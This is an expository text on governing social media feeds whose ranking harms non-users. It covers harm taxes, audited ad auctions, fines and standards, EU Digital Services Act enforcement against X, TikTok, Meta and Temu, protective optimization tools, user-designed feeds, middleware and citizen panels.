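The designer never needs a single formula that covers everything, which helps when nobody knows how to write one. A platform could address gaming in the same way, by checking its classifiers against new human judgements and replacing any classifier that writers have learned to fool.

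But the guarantee depends on several conditions. The designer has to know the current state of the omitted values well enough to tell which matters most. The algorithm must not waste resources, for example by reducing well-being without gaining any revenue. If it might, the only way to guarantee against a loss in the model is to switch it off immediately. The algorithm must also change the world only a little between reviews, and must not prevent people from changing its objective.

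For democratic quality, timing is the hardest condition to meet. A platform can change its ranking in a day and measure the effect on visits within a week, but a decline in political knowledge or in willingness to accept an election result might take years to show up in surveys. By then the platform could have revised its ranking dozens of times based on engagement alone.

The proof also assumes that the designer wants to increase total value. When Facebook revised its objective after its "bad for the world" test, it restored visits by leaving more of the objectionable posts in place.

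## The case for pricing or regulating the harm from outside

When Facebook tested a way to demote posts that were "bad for the world", it kept the weaker version because the stronger one reduced visits. Supporters of outside intervention expect platforms to make the same choice wherever a harm term is expensive. If such a term costs a platform €10 million a year in lost advertising and spares other people €30 million of harm, the platform gains nothing by keeping it, and a rival without one may attract some of its users. A government can change this by making it cost the platform more than €10 million a year to leave the term out, and by holding its rivals to the same rule.

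### Taxing harm and taxing advertisements

A corrective tax, also called a Pigouvian tax after the economist Arthur Pigou, charges people for the harm their decisions do to others. The tannery upstream of the fishery earns €100 from a batch of hides but does €150 of damage, so a €150 tax would make it stop. If the damage, and therefore the tax, were only €60, the tannery would pay and carry on. To set the tax, the government needs to know the damage but not how much the tannery earns from the hides.

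A corrective tax on a feed would have to depend on the harm each post does. Nobody can measure that for billions of posts, so governments tend to tax things that are easier to count, such as advertising revenue. The table compares three taxes on three hypothetical posts, in euros per thousand views.

| Post | Revenue | Harm to outsiders | Left after a flat €1 tax | Left after a 20% revenue tax | Left after a tax equal to the harm |
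|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry rumour | 5.00 | 3.00 | **4.00** | **4.00** | 2.00 |
| Local news | 4.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.20 | **4.00** |
| Charity appeal | 0.80 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

Only the tax on harm makes local news the most profitable post. The flat tax makes the charity appeal unprofitable and leaves the rumour as the most profitable post. At €4.50, the rumour would be the only profitable one. A revenue tax never changes which posts are more profitable than others, because it takes the same share from each. The flat tax and the revenue tax can reduce harm only by shrinking the whole business, which makes sense if most of the activity is harmful. Taxes on data have a similar problem, since the right rate differs from person to person.

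Austria, Maryland and India have all taxed online advertising, but none of them based the rate on how much harm an advertisement or post does. Austria introduced a 5% tax on online advertising revenue in 2020. Maryland followed in 2021 with rates from 2.5% to 10%, depending on a company's worldwide revenue. Companies have fought the Maryland tax in court. In August 2025, a federal appeals court struck down a clause that stopped them from listing the tax on customers' bills, but left the tax in place. India abolished its 6% levy in April 2025.

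The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson have proposed a much higher tax, 50% of a company's digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year, to make other business models more attractive. The tax could change what platforms show as well as how big they are, though not always for the better. In the model by Liu and colleagues, a subscription platform removes twice as many users' posts as one funded by advertising, which is more than is socially optimal.

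### Auctions with random audits

Parker and colleagues propose a way to charge advertisers for harm while checking only some of them. Platforms sell advertising space by auction. If the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, each advertiser has a reason to bid what the space is worth to them. Suppose one advertisement is worth 10 to its advertiser and does 15 of harm to other people, while another is worth 8 and does no harm. The harmful advertiser wins and pays 8. That payment only moves money to the platform, so society gains 10, loses 15 and ends up 5 worse off.

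Now suppose the platform audits some bidders after the auction, works out how much harm their advertisements do, and fines them. If the expected penalty is 15, the harmful advertiser cannot profit and stays out. The harmless one wins, and society gains 8. The platform doesn't have to audit everyone, because it can raise the fine to make up for the bidders it misses:

Fine = expected penalty / probability of an audit

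With a one-in-ten chance of an audit, a fine of 150 gives the same expected penalty of 15.

In this version, even losing bidders may have to pay, so the penalty affects whether advertisers enter but not what they bid once they have. The auction can therefore still choose the advertisement with less value to society. An advertisement worth 18 to its advertiser that does 6 of harm has a net value to society of 12. If the advertiser enters, it bids 18 and beats the advertiser of a harmless advertisement worth 14. Parker and colleagues also study audits that penalise only the winners. The harmful advertiser then subtracts the expected penalty and bids 12, so the harmless one wins. In principle, this version can reach the social optimum.

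An alternative would be to let the people harmed bid against the advertisers. This would favour people with more money. It would also require bidders to look at an advertisement to judge whether it deserved their attention, and by then they would already have given it that attention.

An audit fine of 150 deters only an advertiser who can pay it. If the platform can recover just 10 from a scammer who then disappears, the expected penalty is 1, and the scammer still gains 10 − 8 − 1 = 1 by entering. The model also assumes that an audit reveals the true harm, which is a strong assumption for political advertisements.

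The platform may not want audits either. In the first example, it earns 8 without them and nothing with them, because the remaining bidder has no rival. If there were a third, harmless bidder worth 7, the platform would earn 7 with audits, minus their cost. The law might therefore need to require a profit-seeking platform to run them.

Parker and colleagues simulated such auctions using posts on X and the Community Notes that users wrote about them. They estimate that audits of political advertisements on one major platform would be worth roughly $1–10 million a month to society. They warn that this is not a reliable forecast, and the figure depends heavily on the value they assumed for harm to outsiders.

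### Why a bigger fine may not help

A government could instead fine platforms for failing to prevent harm. Similar fines work fairly well for oil spills, where investigators can often identify the ship. A shipping company that pays for every spill, however careful it was, has a reason to take the right precautions. But when false stories contribute to a riot, it is much harder to prove which platform's mistake caused it. A regulator might therefore set a standard for adequate precautions and fine only the platforms that fall short.

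Khan and Wright (2022), in *Disinformation, Stochastic Harm, and Costly Effort*, prove that under their assumptions, no fine attached to a fixed standard can produce enough effort. Suppose the best level of effort for society is 60, and each point costs the platform €1 million a month. The regulator's standard describes what the platform must catch, which at first takes an effort of 60. But people who spread disinformation learn to get around the description, and a year later an effort of 50 satisfies it. A platform that drops to 50 saves €10 million a month and still complies, so it owes no fine, however large the penalty for a breach.

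A regulator can do better by tightening the standard after each harmful event, because the platform then has a reason to prevent such events. However, Khan and Wright prove that the new standard must require more than the best level of effort.

Suppose that cutting effort from 60 to 50 saves the platform €10 million a month and raises the monthly chance of a riot by 5 percentage points. After a riot, the tougher standard applies for ten months. If the standard demands 60, a riot costs the platform at most €100 million in extra effort. The added risk is then an expected loss of at most €5 million, less than the saving, so the platform drops to 50. If the standard demands 90, a riot costs at least €300 million. The expected loss is then at least €15 million, more than the saving, so the platform stays at 60.

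A platform that overreacts in this way will probably also remove or demote posts that do little harm.

Even a regulator with the platform's technical skills and full knowledge of the harm could set the wrong standard, because the best level of effort also depends on what precautions cost the platform. Khan and Wright suggest looking for ways to make platforms reveal those costs.

Their main result relies on the regulator being unable to keep the standard up to date by itself. A regulator with good access to platforms' data could revise the standard regularly instead of waiting for a riot.

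### The duties in the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act instead requires the largest platforms to look for harms themselves and keep their assessments current. According to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), the strictest rules cover platforms and search engines that reach about 10% of the EU's population each month. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, extended them to ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in August 2026.

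Article 34 requires these companies to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks from their services, including their algorithms. These risks include illegal content, damage to fundamental rights such as privacy, and "negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". Article 35 requires the companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them.

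These duties extend to people who don't appear in a click log, such as a neighbour without an account who believes a false rumour about polling hours. Under Article 34, the platform has to consider whether its ranking spreads such rumours. If it does, Article 35 requires a response, but the platform can choose which one. For example, it could add a harm term or show every local user the correct hours.

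The DSA does not set a weight for harm or a numerical limit on it, so the platform and the Commission can disagree about how much engagement it is proportionate for the platform to give up.

Other duties make it easier to check what platforms do. Platforms must pay for independent audits, share data with researchers and explain their algorithms to regulators. They must also offer a feed that does not use profiling.

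If the Commission suspects a breach, it can investigate and issue preliminary findings. The company can respond to these accusations before the Commission makes a final decision, which can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover and an order to change the service. A company can avoid this by making binding commitments, as Meta did over its tools for reporting illegal content and challenging moderation decisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

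### Fines and preliminary findings so far

The table lists the main actions from December 2025 to December 2026.

| Date | Company | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | X | Transparency and deceptive design | **Final:** €120 million fine |
| February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary |
| May 2026 | Temu | Assessing the risk of illegal products | **Final:** €200 million fine |
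| July 2026 | Meta | Addictive design | Preliminary |
| July 2026 | TikTok | Protection of minors' accounts | Preliminary |
| July 2026 | AliExpress | Assessing and reducing the risk of illegal products | **Final:** €550 million fine |
| November 2026 | TikTok | Repetitive recommendations | Preliminary |
| December 2026 | Meta | Scam advertisements | Preliminary |

The three fines are for misleading design, poor transparency and unsafe or illegal goods. Neither the fines nor the preliminary findings in the table concern the effect of a feed on civic discourse or elections.

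The Commission fined X under the DSA on three grounds. It said X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users and exposed them to scams. Goodwin's *EC Issues First Non-Compliance Fine Under the DSA* describes the other two grounds as an inadequate archive of advertisements and barriers to researchers. X called the investigation "incomplete and superficial", and in February 2026 X, its parent company and Elon Musk appealed. In July, the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the violations, according to BSS/AFP's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). The US Justice Department asked in September to join the case on X's side. The Commission said it was ready to defend the fine in court, according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

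The Commission's February findings on TikTok concern features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which it says can put users into "autopilot mode". In the November findings, which are more directly about ranking, the Commission accuses TikTok of drawing people into "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos about sadness, self-harm or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. The investigators concluded that TikTok's tools for varying the feed do not work, and that pressing "not interested" loses its effect after a while.

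The European Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want instead of signals such as viewing time. That would change the objective function, and officials described the case as "addressing a business model". TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026).

The change might help users but nobody else, since the feed that Milli and colleagues simulated from stated preferences was about as hostile towards readers' political opponents as before.

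In July, the European Commission provisionally found that Meta had not properly assessed the risks of autoplay, infinite scroll and personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram. It also judged Meta's time-management tools and parental controls ineffective, according to MLex (2026). The December findings concern scam advertisements, which the Commission says users in the EU saw billions of times. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticises Meta for failing to learn from experience over four annual risk assessments. One remedy it suggests is verifying advertisers' identities, which would also make it easier to collect fines from them.

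### Would the fines change a platform's mind?

Eunews (2026) points out that AliExpress's fine is less than 1% of the €120 billion turnover of its parent company, Alibaba. The share is about 0.46%, which would be around $0.7 billion of Meta's 2024 revenue. Meta estimates that verifying every advertiser could cost it nearly $10 billion, including lost revenue. A fine of 0.46% would not make verification worthwhile, but the maximum of 6% would come close.

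These figures compare a European penalty with a worldwide change, and verifying advertisers only in the EU would cost much less. The Commission can impose further penalties if a company ignores its decision, so the order to change may matter more than the fine. Temu has agreed to analyse the risks specific to its service, examine whether its recommender systems spread illegal goods, and use "reliable metrics" to test its remedies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026).

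### Harms that are hard to define

To check Temu's risk assessment, the Commission had testers buy products from the site. There was at least an established way to test the chargers, and many of them failed basic safety tests. Many of the baby toys were dangerous. Temu called the fine disproportionate and said the decision concerned its first assessment, from 2024, not its current systems.

No equivalent test exists for damage to civic discourse. A platform could reasonably count an accurate report of a minister's bribery as a benefit, while a regulator could point to the hostility it caused as a risk. Even the findings on addictive design have been criticised as too loosely tied to the law. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that the July case against Meta has a "contestable legal basis" and makes more sense as strategy and symbolism.

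Courts often have to give meaning to vague duties, such as the duty to take reasonable care, and companies learn from each case what the law requires. They learn less when the reasoning is secret. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, notes that the European Commission did not publish its decision against X, and that the public could read it only because a committee of the US House of Representatives released it.

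The Commission also keeps its methods for testing TikTok secret so that platforms cannot game them. Secrecy is a reasonable precaution given Khan and Wright's result, but a platform that does not know the test may struggle to tell whether its changes go far enough.

### Platforms that assess themselves

The DSA requires companies to write the first account of the harm they do. A company that describes a serious risk gives the regulator evidence against itself, so it has some reason to play the risk down. In TikTok's case, the Commission noted that the company had already identified some of the problems in its own assessments.

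*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 assessment. TikTok rated a broad group of risks, including extended use and repeated exposure to similar videos, as "Medium-High" before accounting for its safeguards and "Medium" after. Its evidence for the lower rating included removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide and dangerous challenges. But its main safeguard against repetition applies to videos that don't break the rules, so the removals don't show whether it works. TikTok also does not disclose how much repetition it tolerates, and it judges its user controls by how many people use them, not by whether they help.

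The Commission fined Temu €200 million solely for a poor risk assessment, which relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about Temu's own site. The fine gives companies a reason to assess their risks more carefully, since a company that understates a risk can be fined heavily if the regulator has independent evidence. The Commission could get that evidence about chargers by buying some, but to find out whether a feed had made voters less informed, it would need a long experiment of a kind that researchers have found hard to run even with a platform's cooperation.

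### Pressure on lawful speech

If a platform is fined for harmful posts it leaves up but not for innocent posts it removes, it will remove too much. Under the earlier cutoff rule, R / (R + L), the cutoff is 50% for a platform that treats both mistakes as equally harmful. If the risk of a fine makes leaving up a harmful post five times as costly to the platform as removing an innocent one, the cutoff falls to 17%, and the platform will remove posts that are 80% likely to be innocent. An equal penalty for wrongful removals would bring the cutoff back to 50%. The DSA gives users a right to challenge moderation decisions, but most people will not bother to appeal the removal of a single post.

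Courts can annul the Commission's decisions, and X has asked them to. ADF International, a legal group that backs X's appeal, therefore overstates the case when it argues that the Commission can define the rules, investigate companies and fine them with "no meaningful checks and balances". The law also makes it very hard to ban a platform. Peers explains that a ban would essentially require a refusal to remove illegal content, along with safeguards that include court involvement. But court cases are slow, and a platform may remove lawful posts to avoid a fine long before a judge rules on one.

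The fine against X is a weak test of this objection, because X was not fined for failing to remove lawful opinions. The November case against TikTok is a better test, because investigators deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. They wanted TikTok to change how it recommends such videos rather than delete them, because the harm came from seeing hundreds in a row.

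Similar rules for political content would be riskier, because governments have a stake in what voters read. A duty to demote posts that harm "civic discourse" gives the officials who enforce it influence over whose posts are demoted. A limit on how often a feed repeats the same theme carries less of this risk, because it can apply equally to a government's supporters and its critics.

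## The case that those affected must decide, not the platform

Adding a harm term to the formula leaves the platform to judge what is good for everyone else, and a legal duty to assess its own risks largely does the same. *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) argues that even a well-meaning company will often judge wrongly, and that the people affected need ways to act against the system themselves. Other proposals would give the decision to users who design their own feeds, to independent ranking services or to panels of citizens.

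### The externality as a shortfall

Kulynych and colleagues describe a system by its settings, θ. For a feed, these would include the weights in the ranking formula. Three functions depend on the settings:

- U(θ), the provider's utility, is what the company gains from the system.
- B(θ), true social benefit, is what the system does for everyone it affects.
- B̂(θ) is the provider's own version of B.

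They imagine an unusually generous provider. It first discards any setting that it could change to raise U or B̂ without lowering the other. From the remaining settings, it picks the one with the highest B̂, whatever that costs in profit. Call this choice θ*, and let θ° be the setting it would have picked had it known B. The externality is:

ΔB = B(θ*) − B(θ°)

A negative ΔB is a shortfall in true benefit caused by the difference between B̂ and B. This definition of an externality is broader than the usual one because it also counts harm to the company's own users.

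Suppose θ is the average number of local news stories on each screen of a feed, and B(θ) = −(θ − 1)², so one story is ideal. A provider that aims at 1.1 causes a shortfall of 0.01. One that aims at 1.2 causes a shortfall of 0.04, so doubling the error quadruples the shortfall. Kulynych and colleagues derive a similar approximation for a wider class of functions with a single peak.

The loss grows quickly as the error increases, but by the same mathematics, small errors cause little loss. In this example, a provider that halves its error recovers three-quarters of the loss, which is a good reason to keep improving harm estimates.

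Better estimates do not help if the company has other priorities. Suppose it knows that one story is ideal but earns most by showing two. If it compromises on 1.5, the loss is 0.25, more than six times the loss from aiming at 1.2 by mistake.

### What a better estimate leaves out

Companies learn about people mostly through the data their systems collect, so people who don't use a system are left out by design. Kulynych and colleagues give the example of a home-rental site that treats its guests fairly while disrupting the neighbourhoods they stay in. The site has its guests' bookings and reviews, but nothing from the tenant next door whose rent goes up. A company could survey such people, but it would need to know whom to ask and have a reason to ask them.

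Some systems do harm even when the provider understands everyone's interests perfectly. Facial recognition could work equally well for every skin colour and still deprive the whole population of privacy. The shortfall formula does not measure this harm. If the best possible setting leaves people 5 units worse off than having no system, a provider that chooses it has a shortfall of zero. Finding the harm requires comparing outcomes with and without the system, as the campus experiment on TikTok did.

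Kulynych and colleagues also doubt that any function can represent political conflict or unequal power. They imagine software that allocates police patrols with equal error rates across districts. Residents of a minority district might still object that the police have long been used to control them. Allocating patrols more accurately would not answer that objection, because it concerns what the police are for and who commands them. A feed still needs some formula to order posts, so the argument is a reason to care about who chooses the formula and whether others can challenge it.

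### Changing what the system sees

A protective optimization technology is a tool that affected people can use, without the provider's cooperation, to change a system's inputs so that the system does less harm while still optimizing its own objective. The designer looks for the least resource-intensive change that will leave people better off once the provider has adjusted to it.

Kulynych and colleagues illustrate this with Waze, an app that finds drivers the fastest route. Leonia, a New Jersey town near a bridge to New York City, filled with cars at rush hour as the app became popular. The town briefly closed its streets to outsiders, which turned out to be illegal.

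The researchers looked for a legal alternative. They modelled Leonia as a network of 661 road segments and assumed that Waze sends drivers through town whenever that is quicker than the highway. The town can slow a segment with speed bumps, stop signs or a lower speed limit. An algorithm finds the shortest total length of road that the town must slow to make every route through town at least as slow as the highway.

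Driving through Leonia normally takes four minutes, so in the model Waze diverts cars there once highway traffic slows below about 31 miles per hour. If the town can make each road segment take up to 25% longer to drive, Waze doesn't divert cars there until highway traffic slows to 26 miles per hour. With increases of up to 75%, that threshold drops to 19 miles per hour. These figures come from map data, and nobody tested the plan on real streets.

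Leonia's residents would also have slower journeys, and the diverted cars might go through another town. If the highway is slower than the routes through both towns, drivers will take whichever route is quicker, so each town has a reason to make its streets slightly slower than the other's. Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge that their tools can shift harm and start an arms race, which the people with the most knowledge and resources are likely to win.

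The intervention in their second case study also shifts harm. In a simulation, people who could afford it took out and repaid carefully chosen loans so that a bank's software would learn to approve poorer applicants. Adding ten such loans to 800 past ones prevented nine wrongful refusals, but the bank also approved more loans that the borrowers could not repay.

On social media, an arms race could involve many groups at once. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) describes it as inevitable that several campaigns with different goals will target the same system. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) calculates limits on each group's success that depend on the groups' sizes and how well their goals align. If 10,000 users coordinate their clicks to promote local news, a party's 100,000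 supporters can use the same method to promote attacks on its opponents.

People who have never joined a social network have a more basic problem, because they provide almost none of its inputs and so have almost nothing they can change to influence it. Leonia, by contrast, could influence Waze because it controlled the streets that the app measured.

### Feeds built from users' stated wishes

A platform could instead let users describe the feed they want. This is hard because people leave out a lot. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, asked 400 people to describe an ideal feed of posts from Bluesky. A language model then interviewed some of them about the feed's purpose, its topics and the kinds of posts they liked. One person had asked for sports news and got mostly soccer. They told the interviewer they meant American football, basketball, baseball and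 mixed martial arts.

Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the resulting feed, 29% preferred the one based on their first description, and 23% had no preference. People who received written advice instead of an interview were split almost evenly. The interviews raised the share of posts that people approved of from 50% to 56%, although some found the new feed repetitive. The study lasted a single session, so it does not show whether people would still like these feeds a month later.

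In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested a browser extension that asks about preferences while people watch YouTube Shorts. It then inserts and removes videos, and sends YouTube simulated viewing behaviour to steer its recommendations, so it is also a protective technology. Over ten days, 49.3% of the videos shown to its eight users matched what they had said they wanted to see more of, compared with 20.3% for seven people who had to open a separate page to change their preferences or update their feed. One of the seven forgot the tool existed.

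Barua and colleagues call these results suggestive because the groups were small. Participants mostly asked for particular topics and rarely addressed broader habits such as compulsive use. Still, both studies suggest that better tools can reduce internalities by bringing feeds closer to what people want on reflection.

Externalities are another matter. The table compares three hypothetical feeds for one user.

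| Feed | Platform's gain | User's gain | Harm to others | Everyone's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry arguments | **5** | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Jokes about the other party | 3 | **6** | 4 | 5 |
| Local news | 2 | 5 | 0 | **7** |

The platform would choose the arguments. A user given control would choose the jokes instead, which raises the total from 2 to 5 but leaves the harm to others at 4. The feed that Milli and colleagues simulated from users' stated preferences had the same weakness.

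Some tools let users choose values as well as topics. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) gives users sliders, from −1 to 1, for values such as humility and achievement. A user who cares about other people could use the sliders to avoid the jokes. But *Alexandria* (2025), which offers a library of values for re-ranking a feed, warns that people may amplify only values that fit their ideology.

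Even considerate users may do little on their own. Suppose 1,000 people in a town all read the jokes, and each person's feed does 0.004 units of harm to each person in town. Someone who switches to local news gives up 1 unit and is spared only 0.004 units of harm. If everyone switches, each person still gives up 1 unit but is spared 4. A person could therefore reasonably choose the jokes in their own settings and also vote for a rule that gives everyone local news.

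In *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, Milano, Taddeo and Floridi describe the same problem in online shopping. A recommender can serve each customer well by suggesting a cheap single-use plastic product, but the combined waste harms everyone. They argue that designers should treat society as a stakeholder alongside users, suppliers and the platform.

### Independent ranking services

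Most people will not design their own feed, but they might choose one made by somebody they trust. Researchers call services that provide such feeds middleware. A civil rights group could offer one ranking and a newspaper another, both drawing on the same pool of posts. Supporters expect competition to improve the options, and think governments would find it harder to suppress speech by pressuring a few companies.

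Bluesky has allowed this since 2023. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, analysed 88,302 of its custom feeds and interviewed 24 people who make them, along with two developers of feed-building tools. They used likes to estimate a feed's subscribers, because Bluesky does not reveal who reads it. About 39,000 feeds had no likes, the median among the rest was three, and only 121 had more than 1,000.

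Most of the creators interviewed select posts by keyword. They are unpaid hobbyists, and some do not fully understand the filters they have written. They also lack the detailed interaction data that Bluesky holds, so they struggle to learn what their readers want. Giving them that data would help, but it would put personal information in the hands of many more people. Since one person's data can reveal information about another, some of the loss of privacy would fall on people who never chose the service.

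An independent service can reduce harm to others if it is designed to. Stray and colleagues' browser extension reordered feeds without the platforms' help and slightly reduced affective polarization. But the researchers assigned the algorithms at random, so the experiment does not show that people would have chosen them. A service that makes feeds slightly less enjoyable to protect other people may lose users to a competitor that doesn't.

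Aytac, in *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*, also objects that a market in algorithms could break up the shared space that citizens need for arguing and organising, as in the earlier example of the town voting on a dam.

Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving social media for democratic discourse*, propose some more collective versions. Communities could publish feeds based on shared values, and users could vote in a daily ballot to boost, say, local news. Nobody has tested the ballot. It would address the problem of the 1,000 townspeople, but people without an account would still have no vote.

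### Citizen panels that set the weights

Aytac's own proposal gives non-users a say. Each of the largest platforms would have a board of 51 citizens, chosen by lottery for three-year terms, with legal power to make binding decisions about its algorithms. The board would include users of the platform and could recruit its own experts.

Aytac prefers a board chosen by lottery to government control, because politicians who ran the ranking could influence how voters judge them. Elections to the board would favour candidates with money and organisation, and a lottery is much harder to rig.

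A board member who enjoys the jokes in the table might still vote, as a citizen, for a formula that ranks them lower for everybody, much as a smoker may support a smoking ban.

*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) offers one way to turn such judgements into numbers, though for public budgets rather than feeds. Participants distribute points among shared values. If "curiosity and interest" receives 19% of the points, it gets 19% of the money set aside for those values. Participants also decide together how much to set aside and how much to leave to individual votes.

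A harm weight is harder to judge than a share of a budget. A panel might do better to compare sample feeds and let engineers find the weight that produces its preferred feed. In the earlier three-post example, the panel would only have to decide whether the heated argument about turnout or the election office's notice should come first, which ordinary citizens can debate without doing the maths. *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (2025) suggests another division of labour, in which a representative sample of the public scores news stories for civic value and the recommender uses those scores to reorder them.

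Panels could also decide about data. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes "collective consent assemblies", which could give people a say when others sell data that also exposes them. A simple majority vote might not protect them. Suppose a platform offers ten people 0.6 each for data that will reveal all their traits. Seven of them value their privacy at 0.5 and would accept, while the other three value it at 3 and would each lose 2.4 if the sale went ahead. Some citizens' assemblies pass on only recommendations that more than 75% of members support, and that rule would block this sale, which only 70% would support.

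Of the three ways to move the decision, panels are the most likely to take externalities into account, but they can still miss some. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a simple lottery for 51 seats has more than a one-in-three chance of selecting nobody from it. Aytac's boards are national, so nobody on them would represent people harmed in other countries. A panel can also misjudge true benefit as easily as a company can.

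People know some of their own interests better than a company does, as Kulynych and colleagues argue. That knowledge is less useful to a panel dealing with leaked information or a gradual shift in political opinion, because the people affected may never notice either one. The panel would need independent research on those harms as much as a regulator does.

Most panels so far have given advice. In Canada, 42 randomly selected people spent more than 40 hours studying false information and harmful speech online and agreed on 43 recommendations, according to The Tyee (2026). They wanted a federal commission to oversee platforms, and they wanted platforms to have a duty of care towards users. Meta has piloted three online assemblies on misleading climate content with the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy. Neither example shows how a company would behave if a panel could order it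 to accept lower revenue.

### The case for leaving the decision with the platform

Platforms have expertise in ranking that outsiders lack, but that doesn't give them the right to choose its goals. Their engineers know how changing one weight affects the rest of the system, and they can test the change on millions of people first. The Bluesky creators' difficulties show how hard ranking is without such resources. A panel could still decide how much engagement to give up for privacy and leave the engineers to work out how.

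Speed is a stronger argument for letting the platform decide. If a false rumour about polling hours spreads on the morning of an election, the platform has to act before a panel could meet. In AI policy, *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* finds assemblies well suited to questions about goals and acceptable risk, where working slowly is an advantage, but does not ask them to diagnose urgent technical problems. A panel could therefore set rules once a year and review afterwards how the platform had applied them in emergencies.

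Platforms can also argue that secrecy and central control make them harder to manipulate. Spammers benefit from knowing the exact cutoffs, and a daily ballot would attract fake accounts. A panel chosen by lottery is less exposed to fake accounts, but lobbyists would have three years to try to influence the same 51 people. However, a company has less reason to stop manipulation that brings in money, as Meta's internal documents on scam advertisements suggest.

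The last argument is editorial freedom. A newspaper chooses its front page, and a law that gave the choice to a panel would restrict the press even if the panel chose well. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's curation of posts under its own standards as protected expression, but left open the status of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A binding panel could therefore face a serious constitutional challenge in the United States. A company could avoid this by setting up a panel voluntarily, but could then abolish it as soon as a decision became too expensive.
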